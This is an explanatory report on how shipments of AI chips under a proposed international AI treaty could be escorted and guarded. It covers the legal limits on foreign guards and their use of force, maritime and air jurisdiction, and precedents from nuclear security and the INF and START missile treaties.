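# Choosing escorts for treaty-controlled AI chip shipments

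## What would the escorts guard, and against whom?

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best-known example is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which performs roughly a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts its price at $40,000. Ordinary laptops and phones don't contain chips like this. Since chips differ in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the computing capacity of an H100 counts as two.

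Some researchers want governments to limit AI development by treaty because they fear that future systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. No such treaty is in force. Most proposals rely on controlling AI chips, which are easier to count than software because they are expensive and physical. The strictest proposals would have governments gather chips from scattered sites into declared facilities where inspectors can watch them, a step known as consolidation. This would require moving part of the world's stock by road, sea or air. Escorts are the people, armed or unarmed, who would travel with these shipments to guard them.

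### Why a treaty would move chips

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, explains the reasoning for consolidating chips. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but anyone with a copy of the finished model can run it on a few, so governments have the best chance of intervening during training. A ban on large training runs works only if inspectors know about every large group of chips. For now, relatively few big data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, but Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects it to become more dispersed. Once chips have spread to many small owners, governments may never be able to gather them again.

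The chips would not need to be moved if inspectors could monitor each one remotely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) considered that option but deferred it. They cite an estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since that estimate appeared. Until such controls exist, they think consolidating the chips is the only feasible option short of destroying them.

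Their paper includes a complete draft treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council, which would act by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the register of chips and coordinate inspections. The parties would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor runs above 10²².

### The rules for a journey

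Article V of the draft requires each party to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) on its territory and consolidate it into a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. Splitting a cluster to stay under the limit counts as evasion. Broken chips count as working ones until the Technical Body certifies their destruction, so they would travel under the same rules.

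A party that plans to move AI chips, at home or abroad, must give the Technical Body at least 14 days' notice, and the chips may not leave until the Body approves. Inspectors get the chance to observe the transfer, may accompany the domestic authorities, and have a right of access to transport hubs. The Technical Body may also ask for chain-of-custody records, which show who held the chips at each step. When a shipment crosses a border, the sending and receiving parties coordinate with the Technical Body on routing, custody and receipt. In an emergency, a party may move chips first and report the move afterwards.

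The journey would be well witnessed, but no provision settles who guards the load. The text mentions "custody" without assigning it to anyone. It neither permits nor forbids weapons, and it gives inspectors no instructions for when a truck leaves the agreed route. The closest thing to a guard duty is in an appendix on carrying out the plan, which sends personnel from the domestic authorities and the international verification effort to the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone smuggling chips out. That duty covers the buildings. For chips on the road, the same appendix has international inspectors accompany "all major chip transfers", without defining "major", but their purpose is to account for the chips.

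Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and leave much of the detail to later annexes. An earlier web version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says its drafters are not policymakers and not well versed in international law. So the gap is probably an oversight or a detail left for later. Leaving it for later is awkward, though, because an annex on escorts would have to settle whether foreigners may carry guns on a party's roads.

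Much of the world's stock of chips would never be moved. Under the draft, a data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents may become a monitored facility where it stands, and its chips must leave only if the operator cannot make the site secure. Scher and colleagues allow, however, that some sites might eventually move away from population centres. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents must go into a manageable number of shared facilities, where the owners keep title to their chips and use them remotely. The draft has no general rule for sizes in between.

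The typical load would thus be small, perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred chips from a start-up or a research organisation. There would be many such loads over a long period. Under the appendix, authorities register clusters above 10,000 on day one, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, while the smallest covered clusters take until the end of the second year. This schedule is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in Article V. On either timetable, an escort service would spend most of its time on modest domestic trips.

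Other provisions would require rarer and more difficult shipments. Factories would send new chips to declared facilities under continuous tracking. A state that withdraws from the treaty must give 12 months' notice. In that time, it must either make all its covered clusters permanently inoperable or hand them over for removal from its territory to a place under control that the Executive Council approves. Scher and colleagues also mention, without adopting it, placing key infrastructure in third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if a party left the treaty. These shipments would be large and cross borders, and in a withdrawal the sending government would have fallen out with the rest of the coalition.

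### What other proposals provide

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that only one, the draft by Scher and colleagues, includes consolidation. The rest focus on checking chips where they already are. For instance, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, chiefly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Proposals designed to keep chips in place have little reason to discuss escorts.

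Koopmanschap and Barten briefly note that someone could acquire chips outside the agreement during transport, and that this gets easier as the quantity needed for a violation falls. But they assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which they concede may become constraints before the technical limits do. They leave the question of who would operate the control regime to later research.

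The 2026 proposals do not obviously fill this gap. In July the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, speaking for the group, described to Lawfare as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the economist Gan's summary (*Agreements Have a Clock*, 2026), the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, with inspectors from both taking part. The list of chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* covers registration, inspection and government permission to resell. Neither that list nor Gan's summary includes escorts. Barnett's outline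 of a restraint regime adopts consolidation from Scher and colleagues, and its key elements also concern facilities, production and research. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verification between rivals, treats chip tracking as essential but out of scope, on the ground that the solutions are more political than technical.

### What a missing load could do

Inside a monitored facility, inspectors can use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Most of these methods fail on a truck, because a chip in a crate is switched off. It draws no power and sends no data. Inspectors have to rely instead on seals, a tracker on the vehicle and the people who travel with it.

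How much a loss would matter depends on its size, and Scher and colleagues supply the figures. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and about twice as many at the coarser 8-bit precision. They assume 8-bit training in which the chips achieve half their theoretical speed, so the halving cancels the doubling. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the time that N chips need to reach the banned threshold is

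days = 10²⁴ ÷ (N × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 11,700 ÷ N.

A single H100 would need about 11,700 days, or 32 years. A hundred would need about 117 days, and a thousand about 12.

| H100s | Days to 10²² operations (monitored) | Days to 10²⁴ operations (banned) | Registration date in the draft's timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 11,691 | none |
| 16 | 7.3 | 731 | year 2 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 117 | day 100 |
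| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.7 | day 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.2 | day 1 |

This calculation counts only the time after the chips start running. Thieves would first have to install them, which would take servers, fast links between the servers, cooling, and staff who know how to train a model. A thousand H100s draw 700 kilowatts, not counting cooling. The formula also assumes that ten times as many chips finish in a tenth of the time, and Scher and colleagues call their utilisation figure optimistic. Twelve days is therefore a lower limit, and the true delay after a theft could be months.

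Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ operations as a cautious threshold, somewhat below the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they count as near the state of the art in August 2025. They admit that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Thieves who stopped at the threshold would have a model well behind today's best, but they could keep training. At the same rate, a thousand chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year.

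Chips lost in transit would be difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. At 100, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Most of the loads that the draft would send by road are of the sizes that are hardest to find, which is a good reason to spend effort on protecting the journey rather than rely on a search afterwards.

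A stolen load of a thousand chips would be small compared with the number already missing or smuggled, and one robbery would not decide whether a treaty survives. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million AI chips are already unaccounted for, and Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. But a theft could do more harm through lost trust than through lost computing power. If a load disappears inside China, Washington cannot easily tell whether robbers took it or the Chinese government sent it to a secret data centre, and Beijing would have the same trouble with a load lost in Texas. An escort would therefore still be useful if it could not save the chips but could give a believable account of where they went.

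### Jobs and dangers

That possibility depends on distinguishing three jobs that people tend to lump together as "escorting." Guarding means deterring or stopping anyone who tries to take the load. Observing means watching and reporting, with no duty to defend anything. Custody means physical control of the chips, including the seals and the vehicles. The draft gives observation to the inspectors, leaves custody for the parties and the Technical Body to arrange, and does not mention guarding. One team could do all three jobs, or different teams could share them. Local police could guard a convoy while foreign inspectors watched the seals, and a container could have two locks, with a different government holding the key to each.

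The threats are considered separately because they differ greatly. *Outside thieves* want money. A thousand H100s were worth more than $30 million at 2025 prices, and thieves have already targeted AI hardware. Armed guards and a secret route are the obvious defence.

*Insiders* are harder to stop with armed guards, because the guards may be insiders themselves. A driver, a warehouse clerk or an inspector can help with diversion, the unnoticed removal of chips from a shipment, and a government that intends to cheat can recruit such people as easily as a gang can. The 14 days' notice in Article V makes this somewhat worse, because many people learn the planned date in advance. Counting the chips at both ends and using observers who answer to different employers help more here than adding armed guards.

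*Seizure by the host state*, the state the shipment is in at the time, would happen openly. Police could stop the convoy on a court order, or soldiers could surround it. No plausible escort could fight off a national army in its own country, so any protection has to come from the political consequences of seizing the shipment, which foreign witnesses would make more serious.

*Seizure by the escort's own government* becomes possible if the guards are foreign. Article XII of the draft lets a party take "Protective Actions", including "interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters", as a last resort when it has credible evidence that someone is building a prohibited system. The other parties agree in advance not to treat a measured action of this kind as a provocation. A government whose soldiers were already escorting the chips would have the means to seize them and a legal argument for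 doing so. The Executive Council reviews such actions afterwards, but if a finding of misuse needs consensus, as the Council's other initiatives do, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

Finally, *a dispute could strand the load* without anyone taking it. One side might accuse the other of switching crates, or a border post might refuse the guards' weapons permits. Under Article XI, a party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to clarify it. The matter may then go to the Council, for which the draft sets no deadline. The draft has no rule on where the chips wait in the meantime or who watches them. A convoy parked for a week at a known place is an easier target for thieves.

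Protecting against one danger can increase another. A heavily armed foreign escort could fight off robbers, but it could also drive away with the chips itself. An unarmed escort would threaten nobody, but a gang with a few rifles could rob it.

### Candidates and tests

Five kinds of escort are worth comparing: the host state's police or soldiers; mixed crews from rival states, such as Americans and Chinese in the same convoy; personnel from a neutral third state; staff of an international agency, either the Technical Body or one of the AI agencies others have proposed; and private contractors. The AI literature hardly discusses the choice, so most of the evidence has to come from other cargoes and operations that governments have guarded or supervised together.

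Four tests apply to each possible escort. The first is legitimacy, meaning whether the parties and the people along the route would accept the guards' role as rightful. The second is sovereignty, meaning how strongly the host state would object to having the guards on its territory. The third is the effect on risk, since an escort may make seizure or diversion more or less likely. The fourth is legal authority to use force, without which armed guards may have to stand by during a robbery or face prosecution for stopping it. That authority can change mid-journey, because a shipment that crosses a border comes under a new host state's law.

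## Who may lawfully use force to protect a shipment?

The answer depends first on where the shipment is. On land, the basic rule comes from a court case about a collision at sea. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested the French officer of the watch, and a court sentenced him to 80 days in prison. France protested that only French courts could try him, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

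The judges ruled for Turkey in 1927. They said that a state has wide freedom to try cases at home about events elsewhere, but may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a treaty or an established custom allows it.

Both halves of the ruling matter for escorts. An American soldier who stops a car on a Chinese road, or a Chinese soldier who stops one in Texas, is using his government's power on foreign soil and needs permission. And if a guard shoots someone, the victim's country may try to prosecute him long after the convoy has left.

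### What the host state has to agree to

The treaty on AI chips could grant this permission, but it would have to be specific, because permission for one activity does not extend to others. Governments usually put such terms in a status-of-forces agreement, a treaty that sets the rights, immunities and permitted weapons of foreign personnel in a host state.

Entry is the easiest term to settle. The host would name the crossing points, the routes and the size of the team, and decide whether soldiers may come in uniform. Weapons need a separate clause covering which guns the guards may bring, who stores them overnight, and whether the police at a provincial checkpoint may confiscate them. The 1951 agreement among NATO members, probably the best-known example, lets visiting soldiers carry arms if their own orders authorise it.

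Host countries are more reluctant to grant powers of arrest. Under the NATO agreement, visiting military police may work outside their bases only by arrangement with the host, and only to keep order among their own troops. If negotiators copied those terms for a chip convoy, the foreign soldiers guarding it would carry rifles but have no police power to detain a local thief. The simplest remedy is to put a local police officer in every convoy.

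If a guard shoots the wrong person, immunity determines which state's courts handle the case. Under the NATO agreement, the guard's own state has the first right to prosecute acts done on duty, and the host state has that right for most other offences. Inspectors from an international agency would have separate privileges. Private guards usually have no immunity, and the Montreux Document, a non-binding intergovernmental statement on military and security companies, does not give them any.

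The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers little of this. The access it gives inspectors amounts to consent to enter and watch. Its article on Protective Actions comes closer to consent to force, but a host's promise not to take offence at a seizure does not clearly permit armed vehicles on its roads, and its lawyers would surely raise that objection.

A host can also withdraw its consent. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held that the Democratic Republic of the Congo could do so at any time and without formalities when it had consented to Ugandan troops on its territory. Once consent ends, the *Lotus* rule applies again in full, and the guards must stop work and leave. Under the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, soldiers who stay after their agreement has ended commit an act of aggression. So a government that wanted the chips could cancel its consent halfway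 through a journey, and the guards would then be in the country unlawfully.

Negotiators could make this harder by requiring a period of notice, or by providing that consent to a particular journey lasts until the load arrives. The 12 months' notice that the draft requires for leaving the treaty would help only if the escort agreement ran for at least as long. A host that broke such a promise would be violating a treaty, and the other parties could protest and retaliate, but the guards probably could not lawfully fight the host's police over it.

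### Protecting people and protecting chips

The rules on when a guard may fire a rifle are separate from his permission to carry it. Nearly every legal system lets anyone, whether a soldier or a truck driver, use necessary force against an attacker who threatens their life or someone else's. The law on defending property usually allows much less, such as blocking a thief's way or holding on to him, and the limits vary by country. Police officers may also stop, search and arrest people who are not attacking anybody. A foreign guard can get police powers only from the state he is in.

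For police, the usual international standard is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, which a UN crime congress adopted in 1990. The principles also cover soldiers exercising police powers. They are not a treaty, but governments are expected to respect them in national law and practice. Officers must try non-violent means first, as far as possible, and keep any force proportionate to the offence and to what they are trying to achieve. They may fire at people only when milder means are insufficient, and only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest a person who presents such a danger or stop that person's escape. Intentionally lethal shooting has a stricter test and must be "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Officers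 should also identify themselves and give a clear warning, unless a warning would put people at risk or be pointless.

Protecting property is not among these grounds. *Police use of force*, a scholarly chapter, states that using firearms purely to protect property is always unlawful, even when nothing else will stop an unarmed thief. Proportionality limits how much force is lawful, even when more would be necessary to stop the theft. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which oversees the main treaty on civil and political rights, gives self-defence as an example of a killing that may be lawful. It adds that any such exception needs a basis in law and institutional safeguards against abuse.

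National laws do not all meet this standard. Heyns's 2014 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* urged a concerted effort to bring domestic rules on lethal police force into line with the standard. A convoy could therefore cross from a country whose law tolerates shooting a fleeing thief into one where doing so would be murder.

Under the present standard, lethal force to protect the chips alone is probably unlawful. Supporters of a treaty could reply that AI chips are not ordinary property, because thieves might use a stolen load to train a system that kills people, so stopping the theft could count as preventing a serious crime that gravely threatens life. But even with a thousand H100s, the thieves could need months to reach the draft's banned threshold, and in the meantime the police can chase the truck, close roads and search buildings. It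 would therefore be hard to show that a shooting on the first night was strictly unavoidable. A stolen nuclear bomb would be different because it is already a weapon. Governments could declare chip theft a grave crime, but this would not make the danger more immediate.

This matters less against armed robbers, because a gang that points guns at the guards is threatening their lives, so the guards may shoot back. It matters much more when an unarmed driver turns off the route with the load, or when local officials arrive with a court order. Guards would have little lawful use for a rifle in either case. Heavy containers, remote engine cut-offs and armoured vehicles would help more. The United Nations principles recommend non-lethal weapons and bullet-proof transport for a similar reason, to reduce the need to fire.

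### Ships and their flags

The high seas have no host state. A ship there is under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the state that registered it, and the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes that jurisdiction exclusive, with a few exceptions. The judges in the *Lotus* case said that if a warship comes upon a collision between a vessel from its own country and a foreign one, its captain may not even send an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence.

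Under the same rule, if a gang loaded stolen chips onto a foreign freighter, the American navy could not board it in mid-ocean without the flag state's agreement. The Convention lets warships board foreign ships on suspicion of piracy, slave trading and a few other things, but not chip smuggling. The parties to a chip treaty could agree to let each other board their ships, but that agreement would not cover ships from states outside the treaty.

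The type of ship also matters a great deal. Warships on the high seas have complete immunity from every state except their own. They keep their immunity in foreign waters and ports, where the coastal state can tell them to leave but cannot search them. Government ships on non-commercial service have much the same protection. Merchant ships do not, even when they carry soldiers. Within 12 nautical miles of the shore, they enter the coastal state's territorial sea, where its authorities have limited powers over passing foreign vessels. In port, the local police may board and search a merchant ship and arrest people aboard, much as they could on land.

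Carrying the chips on a naval vessel would therefore keep them out of reach of the port police. It would also make them easiest for the escort's own government to seize, since nobody else could lawfully board the vessel to get them back.

### The *Enrica Lexie*

On 15 February 2012, Italian marines guarding the *Enrica Lexie*, an Italian oil tanker, made a fatal mistake off Kerala in southern India that led to a ten-year legal dispute. A 2011 Italian law allowed the navy to guard merchant ships in pirate waters at the shipowners' expense. It also made the marines judicial police for piracy cases, so they could arrest suspects. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's award in the case, *The “Enrica Lexie” Incident* (2020), contains both sides' accounts of the incident.

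According to those on the tanker, a small craft appeared on the radar 2.8 nautical miles away and kept approaching. At about 800 metres, two sergeants, Massimiliano Latorre and Salvatore Girone, showed their weapons, and Latorre flashed a searchlight. The two then fired about 20 rounds in total, in bursts at roughly 500, 300 and 100 metres. Girone said he had looked through binoculars and seen at least two men with rifles. But the craft "seemed to be a fishing boat", according to the ship's log. It turned away about 30 metres from the tanker.

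The boat was the *St. Antony*, less than 14 metres long, with eleven men aboard, most of them asleep. Its captain, Fredy, woke to gunfire and found the helmsman, Valentine Jelastine, bleeding from the head. Jelastine and another crewman, Ajeesh Pinku, died. Fredy testified that nobody on the tanker had sounded a siren or fired a warning shot, although his sworn affidavit of April 2012 mentioned sirens, flashing lights and firing in the air. When the arbitrators asked what visible equipment the boat had carried, he named a small knife for cutting fish.

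The shooting took place about 20 nautical miles from the coast, beyond India's territorial sea. That evening the rescue centre in Mumbai telephoned the tanker, mentioned a suspected pirate attack, and asked it to come to Kochi to give evidence, so the captain changed course. Italy later called the request a ruse, but the arbitrators found unanimously that India had not violated the tanker's freedom of navigation.

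Once the ship was in Kochi, the Indian police had all the powers they needed. They took the two marines ashore, over Latorre's written protest that he answered only to Italian courts, and charged them with murder. The men stayed in custody until 30 May, when they got bail on condition that they live within ten kilometres of the police commissioner's office and report there every day. The tanker could not leave until 5 May, eleven weeks after it arrived. India never brought the men to trial. Latorre went home for medical treatment in 2014, and Girone went home in May 2016 after an interim order from the arbitrators.

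In 2020 the arbitrators decided, by three votes to two, that the marines had immunity from the Indian courts because customary law protects state officials for what they do in their official capacity. This applied even though the marines were aboard a merchant ship and might have exceeded their orders. India had to end its prosecution. But the arbitrators also held unanimously that Italy had interfered with the *St. Antony*'s freedom of navigation and owed compensation for the deaths, injuries, damage and moral harm. The case note *The “Enrica Lexie” Incident* reports that the award was better received in Italy than in India.

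Italy paid 100 million rupees on top of earlier payments. Prakash reported that India's Supreme Court closed the case in June 2021 and assigned 40 million to each of the two families and 20 million to the boat's owner. A judge in Rome ended the Italian case in January 2022, finding that the marines had followed their rules of engagement and believed pirates were attacking them. The Italian news agency ANSA (2022) called this an acquittal, but NDTV's *Italy Dismisses Case Against Marines Over Murder Of Indian Fishermen* (2022) describes the dismissal of an investigation, which fits better with the prosecutors' request to drop the charges.

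Immunity saved the marines from a conviction, but one of them still spent most of four years in India. It did not protect the tanker, and any AI chips aboard would have spent those eleven weeks in a foreign port under police control.

Guards on land could rely on the award even less. India argued that immunity does not cover crimes an official commits on the territory of the state that wants to try him. The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal did not decide whether this "territorial tort" exception exists. It reasoned that the exception could apply only to an official who was on that territory without the state's express consent to his duties, and the marines had fired from a ship at sea. India argued that the victims' boat counted as Indian territory, an idea the *Lotus* judges had accepted, but the arbitrators replied that lawyers had since abandoned it.

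A foreign guard on an Indian road would be on Indian territory, so his immunity would depend on what India had consented to. Consent to observe a convoy might not cover shooting at a robber, and if he were still there after India had withdrawn its consent, he might have no immunity at all. A written immunity clause would be far safer than a customary rule, since five arbitrators split three to two over how that rule applied.

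### Permission to fly

A flight avoids the ports but may need more permissions. Every state controls the airspace over its territory. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, treats aircraft in military, customs or police service as state aircraft. Article 3 prohibits them from flying over or landing in another state without its authorisation, and they must follow its terms. An air force carrying chips across a continent would need permission from every country along the route. Any of them could refuse, or insist that the guards stay on the plane with their weapons locked up.

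A chartered civil cargo plane would usually get through more easily than a military transport. After landing, though, it comes under the authority of the local police, as a merchant ship does in port, and armed guards on board would need separate consent. Painting a military transport in an airline's colours would not help, because the Convention classifies aircraft by the service they are used in. Aircraft need no permission to fly over the open sea, which favours long ocean routes that pass over few countries.

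### What the Security Council could add

The only substitute for a host country's consent is authorisation by the UN Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can declare that a situation threatens international peace and authorise states to use force, and all UN members have to accept its decisions. A resolution could allow an escort to enter a country, carry weapons and take "all necessary measures", the Council's customary phrase, to protect a load even if the host objected. It could also let navies board foreign ships carrying stolen chips. It would probably not allow guards to shoot an unarmed thief, although lawyers disagree about how far human rights limits apply under such a mandate.

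A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. This is a serious problem for a treaty led by the United States and China, because they would do the most damage by turning against it and each could veto a mandate against itself. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. A mandate is therefore realistic mainly for a shipment through a smaller state, and only when all five permanent members at least tolerate it.

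The veto could also preserve an escort's authority. If the Council adopted an open-ended mandate on the treaty's first day, while everyone still agreed, ending it would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Neither China nor the United States could then cancel the escort's authority alone. Their diplomats would probably anticipate this and demand an expiry date.

### One shipment, leg by leg

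Suppose Paraguay leaves the treaty and agrees to hand over a thousand chips. The chips go by road into Brazil and on to the port of Santos, by Norwegian merchant ship to Halifax, and by road to a monitored facility in Canada. Inspectors and a team of Norwegian marines travel with them. The inspectors may only watch and report on every leg, but what the marines may lawfully do changes along the route.

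| Leg | Who may arrest | Who may shoot to protect life |
|---|---|---|
| Road in Paraguay | Paraguayan police | Paraguayan police; the marines, if Paraguay has agreed to their weapons |
| Road in Brazil, port of Santos | Brazilian police | Brazilian police; the marines, if Brazil has agreed to their weapons |
| Brazil's territorial sea | Brazilian authorities, within the limits of the law of the sea | Brazilian authorities; the marines, on any conditions Brazil has set |
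| High seas | The marines, if Norwegian law gives them police powers | The marines |
| Canada's territorial sea, port of Halifax, road in Canada | Canadian police, within the limits of the law of the sea until the ship is in port | Canadian police; the marines, if their orders and the arrangements with Canada allow weapons |

On the bridge between Paraguay and Brazil, the Paraguayan police lose their powers at the border and the Brazilian police have none before it, so the two teams have to meet at a fixed time and the trucks should not park in between. The marines need a separate agreement with each country. If Brazil refuses to let them bring their guns, they could fly ahead and join the ship in Santos. The ship stays under Brazilian police authority until it sails.

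The marines have the most freedom on the high seas. They may repel attackers who threaten the crew, and if Norwegian law gives them powers like those of the Italian marines, they may arrest anyone who climbs aboard. They may not chase and capture a pirate boat, because under the law of the sea only warships, military aircraft and other marked government craft may do that. If they killed a fisherman by mistake, they could expect immunity in the victim's country under the reasoning of the *Enrica Lexie* award, but Norway could expect to pay compensation.

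The escort would be easiest to arrange in Canada. Canada and Norway both belong to NATO, so the 1951 NATO agreement already sets rules for visiting soldiers, including their weapons and trials. The marines would still have no power to arrest a Canadian thief.

These arrangements could break down if a storm or engine failure forced the ship into an unplanned port, say in Barbados. The marines would then arrive armed in a country that had not agreed to admit them, and the local police might take their guns and hold the ship during the legal dispute. To avoid that, planners would have to choose fallback ports and sign agreements with those governments before the ship left Santos.

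## Can the state where the chips are be trusted to guard them?

On most journeys the host state's police are the obvious guards. They can already close a road, search a warehouse or arrest a driver who leaves the route, while a foreign escort would have to negotiate for those powers in a status-of-forces agreement. They also know which bridges flood and which truck stops have a history of thefts. If a gang attacks, they can radio the next town for officers with the same powers, whereas a dozen foreign soldiers would have to rely on those same police for backup.

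The volume of work also favours using the host state's own guards, since the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would mean a great many small domestic trips. Governments already guard cash, explosives and nuclear material on their roads. The United States, for instance, moves its nuclear weapons in trucks with armed federal agents. Governments could add chips to that work fairly quickly, whereas a new international force would need recruits, training and the host's permission for every weapon it carried. Keeping armed foreign guards out of the country might also decide whether a legislature ratifies the treaty.

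### The rule for nuclear material

Nuclear security law takes the same approach. Its main treaty covers civilian nuclear material in use, storage and transport. The Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005) states the treaty's central principle, that responsibility for physical protection within a state "rests entirely with that State". The amendment took effect for its first parties in May 2016, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*.

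When material crosses a border, the sending state stays responsible for it until it has properly transferred that responsibility to another state. Under such a rule, Paraguay would be responsible for a load of chips on the bridge to Brazil until a Brazilian official had signed for it. The convention tells governments to give licence holders, such as the operator or the shipper, the prime responsibility for carrying out protection, so the guards may work for a company under state supervision.

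This principle answers only part of the question. The convention covers theft and sabotage, on the assumption that the government wants to keep its material safe. A separate system is meant to catch governments that cheat. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how it works: states declare all their nuclear material, and international inspectors check the declarations. A chip treaty could divide the work as nuclear law does, with the host state guarding the chips and outsiders checking that it isn't cheating.

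### Guards who answer to the likeliest thief

The host government is better able than anyone else to steal the chips. Its officers choose the route, hold the keys overnight and write the report if something goes missing. A ministry that wanted 200 chips for a secret data centre could order the police to swap them for dead ones at a depot. It could also stage a robbery in which soldiers in plain clothes pose as thieves and reinforcements arrive late. If nobody else was there, the other treaty parties would have only the government's word for what happened.

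Replacing the host state's police with foreign guards would only partly reduce the risk that the state takes the chips. A government willing to seize them openly could take them from foreign marines almost as easily as from its own officers. Host guards add the risk that they could help hide a theft. An unarmed foreign observer with a satellite phone would address that risk nearly as well as a foreign platoon, and the host would accept an observer much more readily.

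### How the superpowers moved their missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with missiles, a far more dangerous cargo than chips, and neither asked to guard the other's. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required them to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut their long-range nuclear forces. Under both treaties, each side moved its own missiles, and the other side relied on notices, time limits and inspections.

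The INF text at the Reagan Library (1987) allowed a missile to be only at a listed base or deployment area, at a listed support facility, or in transit. The US State Department's *START Treaty* has similar rules for missiles not loaded in a deployed launcher. The US State Department's *Protocol on Notifications*, part of START, details what each side had to report.

| Movement | Time limit | Notice to the other side |
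|---|---|---|
| INF missile or launcher in transit | 25 days | Within 48 hours after the journey ended, with the route's end points and a position for at least every four days |
| START spare missile in transit | 30 days | Within 48 hours after the journey ended, with an identifying number for mobile types |
| START mobile launcher moving with its missile to another site | 25 days | At least 24 hours before departure, and again within 48 hours after arrival; road launchers also needed a position for at least every four days outside their deployment area |

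Under START, each side could also have no more than 15 per cent of its deployed road-mobile launchers, or five if that was more, away from their home areas for relocation at any one time. A side that lost a missile in an accident had five days to report the approximate place and date and any known circumstances.

The INF Treaty required something close to consolidation. Each side had 90 days to bring all its deployed shorter-range missiles to elimination facilities, and had to keep them there until it destroyed them. Between day 30 and day 90, inspectors from the other side checked the declared numbers at bases and facilities. Just before destruction began, an inspector recorded the type and number of items. The treaty gave inspectors no right to accompany the missiles between these checks.

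For most journeys, then, the rival learned of the move only afterwards. This kept the schedule secret, but the rival could still check the reported positions. If Moscow reported a missile at a rail yard on a certain day and an American satellite photograph showed the yard empty that day, Washington would have had evidence of a lie. Both treaties prohibited interference with such satellites.

A rule modeled on START's 24-hour warning for mobile launchers could make the 14 days' notice in the draft AI treaty safer. The host could reserve a two-week window with the Coalition Technical Body and reveal the departure time only the day before.

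The term "in-country escort" in these treaties can mislead. The US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to START, defines it as a group chosen by the inspected side "to accompany and assist inspectors, monitors, and aircrew members". The INF inspection protocol, in the Federation of American Scientists copy, defines it in almost the same way. When American inspectors visited a Soviet missile base, their in-country escorts were therefore Soviet officials. These escorts did not guard missiles for the other side, and the treaties offer no precedent for foreign guards.

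### Missiles are easier to count than chips

Washington and Moscow could tolerate these rules partly because missiles were large and few. START allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and the largest missiles weighed more than 106 tonnes at launch. An H100 fits in a backpack, and there are millions of AI chips.

The negotiators also closed loopholes. Under the INF Treaty, the longest stage of a missile counted as a whole missile, so neither side could avoid the count by moving missiles in pieces. Inspectors could watch the gates of one factory on each side around the clock, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. Under START, a launch canister counted as holding a missile from the time it first left the plant with one inside. Some of these measures would work well for chips. Inspectors could count every sealed crate as full until someone opened it, and they could watch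 the gates of the few factories that make advanced chips, though watching the gates wouldn't account for chips already in circulation.

The INF Treaty's rules for destroying missiles are also a limited precedent for guarding chips. Before a missile reached the elimination facility, its owner could remove and keep the guidance system and the nuclear warhead, which was the most dangerous part. The other side's inspectors counted the missile body, which was hard to hide. AI chips are more like the warheads because they are small, valuable and easy to store elsewhere.

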